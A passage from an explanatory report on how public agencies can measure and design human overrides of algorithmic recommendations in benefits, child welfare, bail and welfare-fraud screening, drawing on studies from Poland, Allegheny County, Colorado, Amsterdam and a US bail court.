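Removing the paperwork altogether barely changes her behaviour, because her reluctance to override comes mostly from the unequal blame. Making the blame equal lowers her threshold for overriding to about 0.53. But when the blame is unequal, a little more paperwork can be enough to stop her. Once the effort it takes reaches 1, she gains nothing by overriding, even if she is certain the recommendation is wrong.

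Blame can become this unequal even when every manager is fair. Suppose a quality team assigns 10 units of blame to every mistake it finds, but checks every override and only one in ten agreements. An official can then expect, on average, 10 units of blame for a mistaken override and 1 for a mistaken agreement. In Colorado, according to Magesh and colleagues, federal and state teams review a random sample of all unemployment decisions each quarter, so they are as likely to check a mistaken agreement as a mistaken override.

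The numbers are invented, and the calculation is incomplete. Most officials also care about getting the case right. If our official feels an additional loss of 5 whenever she gets one wrong, in either direction, the threshold falls to about 0.74. Claimants can appeal, which exposes some mistaken agreements, and a public scandal can make agreeing riskier than overruling, as it may have done for Dutch officials in 2021. The calculation also assumes she already has a value for *p*. In practice she has to spend time on the file to form an opinion, and she has little reason to do so if she expects to agree anyway. Her opinion may also be badly wrong, particularly if she has just read a persuasive draft.

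### When deference is reasonable

Following the recommendation nearly every time can be the right policy. Suppose that in yes-or-no cases the software is right 90% of the time, an official working alone is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 30% of cases, with the software right in 22.5% and the official right in 7.5%, so she will be wrong in three out of four disagreements. If she knows only that she disagrees with the software, she should usually follow its recommendation.

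There is evidence that professionals defer to AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those who could consult a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Models have improved a lot since then, so ignoring good advice probably does more harm now. When a benefits official overrides a correct award, the claimant is harmed.

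This argument depends on someone having measured the software's accuracy on cases like the one being decided. Australia's health department had not shown that its care levels were right, and the Dutch city did not record an error rate for Avola. Even software that is right 90% of the time overall may nearly always be wrong about people who are paid two months' wages at once. An official who has seen such a person's payslip has information that the software lacks, so the three-in-four calculation no longer applies to her.

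Deference is therefore reasonable if it changes with the evidence. An official who defers sensibly accepts most recommendations, but stops deferring when she has a document the software never received or when the case is of a kind it handles badly. One who defers too much accepts right and wrong recommendations at about the same rate. Chanda and colleagues use two measures to tell these apart. Among physicians who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, 64.3% took the advice. Among those who started with the right answer and received wrong advice, 64.6% kept their own answer. Someone who always deferred would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never listened would score the reverse. A high rate of agreement isn't enough to show whether an official is using good judgement or deferring too much, because that depends on what she thought before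 she saw the recommendation and on who turned out to be right.

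## Measuring whether officials can disagree

The easiest measure of disagreement is the override rate, the share of all recommendations that officials override. An agency only has to count, although Australia's health department could not tell senators how often its delegates had challenged the aged care algorithm. The override rate shows that officials sometimes depart from the software, but not whether they do so in the right cases. For that, an auditor needs two more rates:

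- The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that officials override.
- The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that officials override.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and staff in each office override 50.

| | Office A | Office B | No overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
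| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 10 of 900 | 45 of 900 | 0 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 70 | 140 | 100 |

Two offices can have the same override rate even if one is much better at spotting wrong recommendations. Suppose each office receives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and overrides 50, a rate of 5%. Office A corrects 40 wrong recommendations but overrides 10 that were right, leaving 70 mistakes in total. Office B corrects only 5 and overrides 45 that were right, leaving 140. Office B's staff would have done as well, on average, by picking 50 files at random, and the office would have made only 100 mistakes if they had been unable to override anything.

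For yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce the number of mistakes only if more than half of them correct a wrong recommendation. When 90% of recommendations are right, officials have to override wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate at which they override right ones. When 99% are right, they have to do so at more than 99 times the rate, so it gets harder for officials to improve on the software as it becomes more accurate.

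Counting mistakes gives them all equal weight, though some may do more harm than others. For example, Office B's overrides would do slightly more good than harm if every wrong recommendation was a wrongful refusal, every mistaken override paid someone who didn't qualify, and a wrongful refusal did ten times as much harm as a wrongful payment. An agency should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before it sees the results.

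The override rate limits the share of errors that officials can have caught. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and officials override only 1% of all recommendations, they can't have caught more than a tenth of the errors.

### Poland's unemployed

Clerks in Polish job centres changed just under 1 in 100 of the profiles that software gave unemployed people, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They mostly lacked the time to consider a profile in detail, and also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The stakes were high for people given the third profile, about a third of the total, because in practice job centres had little help to offer them.

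Nobody measured how many profiles were wrong, so the low rate alone doesn't prove clerks were letting errors through. Other evidence suggests they were. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

The low rate may also have hidden some disagreement. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the system rarely overrode it. They found that some clerks worked around the software without openly correcting it. Clerks had many opportunities to do this. For example, when an unemployed person described their main obstacle to finding work, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options, and a different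 choice could change the score. If a clerk changed the score this way, the records would show that the clerk agreed with the software. An auditor should therefore also check how often staff change answers after seeing a result.

### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to test whether officials could catch errors. Workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 they have seen the 1-to-20 risk score for most families. For a time, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw some miscalculated scores.

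*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what workers had done. When the score shown was 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose score was too low, but about 30% of the others. Investigation usually supported the workers' judgement, with the county offering services to more than half of the underscored families it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

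The result was less clear for scores that were too high. The software flagged a report if it put the child's risk of being taken into care at 18 or more, and workers then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. A follow-up with the same title by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used a slightly different sample and found only 41 mistaken flags, so a gap of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. Its regressions on 23,626 reports from before and after the tool's introduction confirmed that workers caught scores that were too low. The follow-up also found hints that workers followed mistaken flags too often, as one would expect if getting approval takes effort.

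These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often workers catch the model's ordinary errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the formula should have produced, but a correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction. The fault also didn't affect families at random. Those whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than even their correct scores suggested, so workers may have responded to something alarming in the call without realising that the score was wrong. That protects the child just as well, but it might not happen with a fault that affected ordinary families.

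The follow-up also estimated what would have happened if the software had decided alone. Workers with the tool investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the software had selected the same number of families by highest score, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The workers' decisions therefore kept the gap at nine percentage points, the same as before the tool, instead of 15.

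### Recorded discussions in Colorado

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied caseworkers' reasoning through transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams would see a risk score. The teams chosen to see one discussed each report and reached a view before looking at the score, then made a final decision.

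Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had meant to take no action but reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Across the reports, they detected no link between the score and the decision. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range. One said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." Caseworkers did welcome scores that matched their view.

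When a score contradicted their judgment, officials looked for faults in the software instead of reconsidering. Some of their reasons were good. The model used past records and not the new report, so its score couldn't reflect that a child had just been injured. Other reasons were wrong. For example, officials assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the model didn't use criminal records.

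These teams could disagree with the software. The study can't show whether they were right to, because it didn't follow the children afterwards. Even the highest score meant only a 35% chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years, so deciding not to investigate such a family was not necessarily a mistake. The county was still introducing the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

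### Bail judges who override the software

The largest of these studies did measure whether officials were right to disagree, and most were not. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. Software recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. By law, the judges were supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low.

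Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, but the rate was much higher for recommendations to detain (54%) than for recommendations to release (12%).

A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% the software rated safest had been released instead.

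Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of those defendants would have misbehaved. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. As an invented example, suppose judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct in 12% of those they release, judges who release 80% see 14%, and judges who release 90% see 16%. Extending the pattern suggests a rate of about 18% if judges released everyone.

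By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the software had made the decisions and released defendants at the same rates. The 10% of judges who did better than the software overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have identified them.

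The two groups differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became less likely to release other defendants. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the study, shows that the drop reached about 12 percentage points.

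New arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. A stronger objection is that the judges had little chance to get information the software lacked. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant any questions.

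### What carries over to tax, benefits and health

That objection probably also explains much of the difference between the judges and the hotline workers. The workers in Allegheny County had heard the call and could look up the original records, which still held the correct figures. Many had also learned to do the job without a score. A benefits official who has a payslip that the software never received may catch errors about as well as they did. An official who sees only a score and the data behind it is in a position closer to that of the bail judges.

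Working conditions are another reason not to apply these percentages elsewhere. The Colorado teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and discussed it as a group, while Nevada hopes its referees will finish some rulings in five minutes. Judges have more independence than a clerk whose supervisor reviews every change. Medicare's reviewers work for companies that earn money from refusals, an incentive that neither judges nor hotline workers face. Officials in tax, benefits and health may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the hotline workers did, but there is little direct evidence either way.

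Tax and benefits decisions are easier to study in one respect, because they often depend on a fact that an auditor can establish later, such as what Dana earned in May. Hotline workers and bail judges have to predict what someone will do. Medical decisions fall in between. An auditor can check whether a patient's records mention numbness, but two good doctors may disagree about whether she needs surgery.

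### What an auditor should collect

An auditor can start by checking how long officials spend on each case, since most case software records when someone opens and closes a file. In Colorado the time ranged from one minute to 40, and the clear cases were the quickest, which suggests that staff give hard cases more attention. If an office spends about 90 seconds on every file, whether it runs to three pages or 60, its officials aren't reading the long ones. Long times are weaker evidence that officials are reading the files, because a file can stay open while the official is at lunch.

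The auditor should then compare how often each official agrees with the software. If officials override 5% of recommendations on average, someone who has handled 200 files should have about 10 overrides, and anything from four to 16 could be due to chance. Chance alone would leave an official with no overrides less than once in 20,000 times. An official with none may be deferring to the software, or her manager may be giving her the easy files, so the comparison works best where the agency assigns files at random.

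The auditor can also compare agreement rates across scores. Officials who weigh the evidence should disagree more often with borderline scores than with extreme ones. If they agree 99% of the time across the whole range, they are probably not weighing the evidence much. The auditor should measure agreement separately for recommendations to refuse and recommendations to approve, because an average can hide a large difference between them, as it did with the bail judges.

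An override rate may change over time for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place people in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards whichever service had free places, and made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year. These overrides were departures from a standard rule that the researchers inferred from past decisions, not from advice that software gave the caseworkers. Still, an agency whose override rate falls should check whether it has run out of places before concluding that its software has improved.

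None of these records shows whether the overrides were right. An auditor can test whether officials override the right recommendations by planting errors in cases where she already knows the correct answer. She might take 100 closed cases, attach a wrong recommendation to 50 and a correct one to the rest, and mix them into the normal queue. If officials override 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations, the estimated catch rate is 40%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 28% to 54%. The 50 correct recommendations show roughly how often officials override when they shouldn't. Without them, an official could get a perfect result by overriding everything.

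The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, because officials who spot an income with an extra zero may still miss two months' wages recorded as one. The agency must also ensure that no planted decision takes effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately causing a fault like Allegheny's for a trial would be unethical, since a wrong score could leave a real child in danger. Using closed or invented cases avoids that problem, but officials may recognise them and take more care than usual.

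To find out how much a recommendation influences officials, the auditor can have some of them judge a random sample of cases without it. Suppose the software recommends refusing 100 claims. If officials who see the recommendation refuse 95 and officials who don't see it refuse 70, it has changed the result for about 25 people. A large effect isn't necessarily bad, since the software may be right about those 25 claims. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright could make a similar comparison for bail decisions because judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks they may have made leniency less risky for the judge, which fits the idea that officials follow software partly to avoid blame.

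Appeals are the easiest way to find errors, but they reveal only some of them. If an agency refuses 1,000 people, 30 appeal and 20 win, the agency knows of 20 wrong refusals but has learned nothing about the 970 who didn't appeal. Appeals also rarely reveal wrongful payments. In Poland, they could not reveal errors because profiling took away the right of appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. For each successful appeal, an auditor should record whether the original official followed or overrode the software. The auditor should also check a random sample of cases in which nobody appealed.

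### When the right answer is unknown

Catch rates are hard to measure mainly because someone has to decide which recommendations were wrong, and for most real cases nobody knows. The best general method is a blind second review, in which another official judges the same file without seeing the recommendation or the first official's decision. If she could see the recommendation, she might follow it for the same reasons her colleague did, and the audit would count their shared mistake as a correct decision.

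Blind reviewers also make mistakes, which can badly distort the measured catch rate. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time and checks all 1,000 cases in Office A. She identifies 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but she also marks 90 of the 900 correct ones as wrong. The office overrode only 37 of these 180 recommendations, so its catch rate appears to be 21% when it is really 40%.

A second blind reviewer solves most of this problem. If both reviewers are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree that 90 recommendations were wrong, and they will be correct about 81 of them.

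| How the auditor identifies wrong recommendations | Office A's catch rate | Office B's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers known | 40% | 5% |
| One blind reviewer | 21% | 5% |
| Two blind reviewers who agree | 36% | 5% |

The two reviewers will disagree about another 180 cases, which a senior official or a panel can settle. If experienced people still can't agree on a case, the auditor should report it as uncertain instead of counting it as an error by the software or the official.

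Reviewing every case twice would be expensive, but a sample is enough. In Office A, the auditor could review all 50 overrides and a random 200 of the 950 cases in which officials accepted the recommendation. If her reviews were accurate, she would expect to find about 13 errors among the 200, which implies about 60 among the 950. The sample is small, so she could say only that the catch rate was probably between 30% and 55%, but that would be enough to distinguish Office A from Office B. If she reviewed only the overrides, she would learn that 40 of the 50 were right but would learn nothing about the errors officials had missed.

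Two reviewers can also make the same mistake because they read the same file. If the file shows Dana's double pay in May as one month's income, both will probably agree that she earns too much. The auditor therefore needs new evidence, such as payslips from the employer, for some of the sample. If the level of care is disputed, a clinician would have to visit the person.

Reviews are least useful for predictions, because even a careful panel can't know whether a child would have come to harm if the county had left the family alone. An agency that assigns cases to officials at random can use the bail study's method instead. The more lenient officials' cases show what happens to people whom stricter officials would have investigated or detained. This comparison doesn't work if managers give the hardest cases to their most experienced staff, which is often sensible.

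## Designing an override that officials can use

When an agency decides whether to use a model, what an override requires and how many cases each official handles, it largely determines which errors its officials will be able to catch. An audit can show that officials miss most of a system's errors, but it comes much later, after the system has made them.

### Whether to use a model at all

Governments often treat a promise of human oversight as enough reason to use a model. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court cases that call for human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

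Green objects that there is little evidence people can do what these policies expect. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". None of the policies that ask for meaningful involvement defines it. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and in most of the studies Green reviewed, they didn't. It is also odd to ask staff to notice when a model is wrong, since agencies usually adopt the model because it predicts better than those same staff.

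The other objection is that a promise of oversight makes bad systems acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's Supreme Court let judges consider a score for the risk of reoffending as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless unless it is allowed to change some sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

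Green would require agencies to justify a system in writing before adopting it. Agencies would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
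| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it would also have to show that they can do so. It would test this in experiments with members of the public, then with its own staff, and keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the written case. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has discussed a published report in an open meeting and approved it.

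Two guides support much of this argument. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists twelve mistaken assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), including that oversight can make up for a defective system. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide for benefits agencies from two American advocacy groups, tells agencies to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate.

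Hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low, which shows that oversight sometimes works. This supports Green's demand for evidence about each system more than it supports general pessimism about oversight. One weakness of the proposal is that it leaves decisions to people whenever the evidence is unclear, which is safer only if the existing process is reasonably good. Amsterdam tested its staff as well as its model.

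### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers decide which welfare applications to send for investigation, and more than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to send fewer people for investigation and find more errors among them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56, and staff could see which facts had raised its score.

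The city also gave its staff several chances to disagree with the model. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one official checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided whether to pay. Staff could also refer an application that the model hadn't flagged, so they could override it in both directions. The city planned training and written instructions to counter automation bias.

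The consultancy Deloitte and the city's privacy advisers approved the project. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates did not, although the city removed several variables in response to its criticism. In March 2022 the council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city wanted the same share of each group to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and test results, shows how much depended on that choice. These are its figures for the first version:

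| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, since they were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong than a flag on a non-Dutch applicant. A model generally can't equalise both measures when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. The city had a good reason for its choice, since its measure counts the people who face an investigation they don't deserve.

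To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases involving applicants from non-Western countries counted for less if they had deserved investigation and for more if they hadn't. In tests, most of the gap disappeared. The city also tested its caseworkers and found a different bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on almost 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now biased against the same groups as the caseworkers were, and that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. In a pilot this small, that gap may be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, chance could easily explain the difference.

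Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it sent more people for investigation and was hardly better at finding errors. The city's evaluation, summarised on its research site openresearch.amsterdam, found that the model seemed to produce fewer false positives than the old method, but the evaluation could not establish whether the model discriminated. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they didn't, the city had no fair comparison. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

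Rutger Groot Wassink, the city's head of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Smart Check shows a limit of overrides that better training wouldn't remove. An official reading one woman's file can decide that her flag is wrong, but can't see that the model wrongly flags women more often than men. The city could check for that only by comparing groups. Its process was close to what Green proposes, except that city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start and had no vote on it. The city then went back to the caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. An agency that rejects a model should hold the process it keeps to the standard it applied to the model.

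### What an override should require

An agency that uses a model has to decide how officials can depart from the model's recommendations. It can reasonably allow no override where the law leaves no choice and the facts are certain, as with a minimum age. Facts are rarely that certain, so officials still need a way to correct the data, such as Dana's income for May.

A free override, which needs no explanation or approval, lets an official act immediately on a payslip that the software never received. But it leaves no record of why she disagreed, and the bail study found that most judges who were free to disagree made worse decisions than the software. Officials may also be unable to use this freedom in practice. In Poland, according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

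When officials give reasons for an override, the agency can learn from those reasons and the claimant can read them on appeal. Asking for reasons also makes disagreeing with the software slower than agreeing, so the form should be short. An official could choose a reason from a list, such as "the software lacks a document", and add a sentence.

Escalation means that the official refers the case to someone senior. This makes favouritism harder and protects the official from blame, because she no longer disagrees alone. However, senior staff may not have time for all the referrals. If an office handles 1,000 cases a week, refers 5% of them, and each referral takes half an hour, the referrals need 25 hours of senior staff time a week. If the agency provides only ten hours, the queue grows by 30 cases every week and officials soon learn not to refer anyone. The exceptional-circumstances route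 planned for Australian aged care could have the same problem.

Agencies can combine these forms. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban mention systems in which staff may change a result only within a certain margin. For example, a nurse might be allowed to change someone's home care by up to three hours a week but have to refer any larger change. The guide advises agencies to document how far staff may depart from a result, whether they must justify doing so, and who is responsible for the decision.

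There is little evidence on which form works best. Green noted in 2022 that some agencies already required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but that researchers still needed to evaluate both. The form may matter less than what the agency rewards. The EDPS describes an experiment by European Commission researchers with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the other one, and tended to put their employer's interests first. If a benefits agency praises staff for saving money, they may therefore make overrides that save money, whatever the form requires.

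### Limiting the number of overrides

An agency may also limit how many overrides an official can make, or a shortage may limit them. If a city has five free places in supported housing, its caseworkers can't make more than five exceptions to give someone a place. Pokharel and colleagues worked out how an official should use a fixed number of overrides when cases arrive one at a time and she doesn't know what later cases will be.

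The official should override only if the gain in the present case is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later:

**Override if gain ≥ V(*n*, *k*) − V(*n*, *k* − 1)**

Here *n* is the number of cases still to come, *k* is the number of overrides she has now, and *V* is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining cases. The difference between the two terms is the extra benefit she can expect later from having one more override. This difference is smaller when she has more overrides left, so a smaller gain is enough to justify using one.

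Suppose two officials in different offices each have one override and two cases left. In each case, there is a 50% chance that an override would help. The possible gains are similar in one office, while in the other most are tiny and a few are huge.

| | Similar gains | Rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when an override helps | 8 or 12, equally often | 1 nine times in ten, 91 once in ten |
| Average gain when an override helps | 10 | 10 |
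| Value of saving the override for the last case | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of using it on the first case | 50% | 5% |

Where gains are similar, the official should override at the first chance, because even a gain of 8 is more than the 5 she can expect by waiting. Where large gains are rare, she should pass up a gain of 1 and wait. Multiplying every gain by 100 would change neither decision. Pokharel and colleagues proved that this holds for a broad class of cases. How often the official should override depends on how uneven the gains are, not on their units or general size.

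The mathematical model suggests that a caseworker with a fixed number of overrides should save them if one might occasionally get someone out of immediate danger, and use them routinely if each helps about equally. Nobody has tested this advice on officials with a fixed allowance, and the caseworkers in St. Louis did not have one. The model also assumes that officials know exactly how much each override would help, which real officials don't.

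Limiting the number of overrides makes sense when each one uses up something scarce, but much less sense when overrides correct mistakes, because every error beyond the limit goes uncorrected. An agency with both kinds should let staff correct facts as often as necessary and limit only the exceptions that use up something scarce.

### When officials see the recommendation

Agencies usually show the recommendation as soon as an official opens the file, which is quickest but probably also the most likely to cause automation bias. They could instead ask officials to record their own view before seeing it. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions made with an algorithm's help, and the EDPS reports that some radiologists are encouraged to work this way.

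An official who judges a case before seeing the software's recommendation has to read the file properly, so the agency loses much of the time it hoped to save. She may also become attached to her own answer, like the Colorado caseworkers who looked for faults in any score that contradicted them. The agency could limit these problems by hiding the recommendation at first in a random 5% of cases. Officials would keep practising, and the agency could see how often the recommendation changes their minds. The agency should still show them the recommendation before the decision goes out. If officials make mistakes in 15% of cases on their own and in 7% with the software, hiding the recommendation completely in 500 cases would cause about 40 extra mistakes.

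An agency could also ask officials for reasons when they agree with a recommendation as well as when they disagree, so that neither choice is easier. If an official accepts 114 of 120 recommendations in a day and spends a minute explaining each acceptance, she will spend almost two hours on explanations, and she would probably start pasting in the same sentence. Asking her to explain a random one in ten would take about 11 minutes and might get more honest answers, though this appears to be untested.

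Some agencies rely on explanations from the software instead, but these can backfire. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. Wrong recommendations did the most damage when they came with limited explanations that were easy to follow.

The evidence for training is stronger. The EDPS cites research showing that people rely less blindly on a system if they have seen it fail during training, so an agency should show new staff real cases that its software got wrong. But Green notes that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Attention also fades when errors are rare. Security staff who watch X-ray screens are sometimes shown a fake weapon and are told at once whether they missed it. An auditor's planted errors could keep benefits officials alert in the same way if the officials also got their results at once. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban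 concede that existing research doesn't show which kinds of oversight work in benefits programs, so an agency should test any of these measures it adopts on its own staff.

### How many people a real review needs

None of these measures helps an official who has no time to read the file. If she handles 120 cases in a 7.5-hour day, she has 3.75 minutes for each. If it takes 30 minutes to read a file properly, she can review only 15 cases a day, and the agency needs eight officials to do what it now expects of one.

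| Arrangement for 120 cases a day | Officials needed |
|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes per case | 1 |
| 10 minutes per case | 2.7 |
| 30 minutes per case | 8 |
| Two officials, 30 minutes each per case | 16 |

A better screen could shorten the reading time, but even at ten minutes a file the agency would need almost three times the staff. Few agencies that bought software to save money will hire eight times as many people. Those that won't can review a sample of files, use the software for fewer decisions, or admit that most of their decisions are automated.

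When an agency uses sampling, one official reads 15 of the 120 files properly and lets the rest through. If 12 recommendations are wrong and she picks files at random, she will probably see only one or two of the errors. She will find more if the agency knows where errors cluster. For example, if 40 cases with irregular incomes contain ten of the 12 errors, reading 15 of those cases would turn up about three or four. She should still read a few of the others at random to catch new kinds of error. The EDPS warns that sampling often finds mistakes only after they have done harm, and does nothing for people outside the sample. An agency can avoid some of that harm by reviewing the sample before it sends out the decisions.

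Using the software for fewer decisions protects more people. Suppose 90 of the 120 cases are approvals in which all the records agree. The software could decide those alone, and two officials could spend half an hour on each of the other 30. Wrong approvals would still cost money, and some claimants might receive too little, but an official would properly consider every refusal. The agency has to build this sorting into the software, because one of the mistaken assumptions the EDPS identifies is that systems will automatically hand difficult cases to a person. A benefits system should do so when, for example, official records contradict the income a claimant has declared.

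The remaining choice is to admit that the decisions are automated, which is better than having one official approve 120 files a day and calling that human oversight. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, agencies should presume the system is automated and design their safeguards accordingly. The agency could then spend the official's salary on people who answer complaints. Claimants would still have to discover the mistakes themselves, and Green points out that many lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review.

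### Getting corrections back to the people who maintain the model

An override corrects one decision, but the fault that caused the error may affect thousands of others. If 40 officials in different offices each correct a decision about a claimant whose employer reported two months' pay together, each may think the error is a one-off. Someone who sees all 40 corrections can fix the rule and search for earlier cases that nobody corrected.

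Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to record when, why and for whom staff change a result, and to use those records to improve the system. They also recommend using information from appeals and customer service calls, because claimants can often spot errors that officials can't. If software attaches a stranger's record to a woman's claim, for example, she will know at once that it isn't hers. The EDPS adds that agencies should tell people what changed because of their feedback. The advice is sensible, but neither guide includes a trial showing how much it improves decisions.

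The people who maintain the model should check overrides before using them to retrain it. In the Office B example, 45 of the 50 overrides were wrong, and a model trained on them would get worse. The maintainers also should not treat every agreement as proof that the model was right, since an official with 3.75 minutes may have agreed without reading the file. Overrides are most useful as a list of cases to investigate. Successful appeals are stronger evidence, because someone has usually looked at the case again.

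Someone also needs the power to act on what the records show. Caseworkers are often the first to notice a problem, but they rarely have any say over the software. An agency should name a person who must respond to their reports within a set time and who can suspend the system. It should also decide before the launch which results would make it stop using the system. Amsterdam said in advance that Smart Check had to be fair and better than its caseworkers, which made it easier to end the pilot when the city couldn't show that Smart Check was fair. Australia's employment department had no such rule for its unlawful benefit cancellations, and it didn't stop them until almost ten months after its lawyers' first warning.

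## Meeting the legal duty to decide

Some statutes require an official to use her own judgement and others forbid it, so always following a score may be illegal under one statute and legal under another. An agency needs to know which kind of statute it is applying before it designs a way for officials to overrule the score.

### Two old rules about discretion

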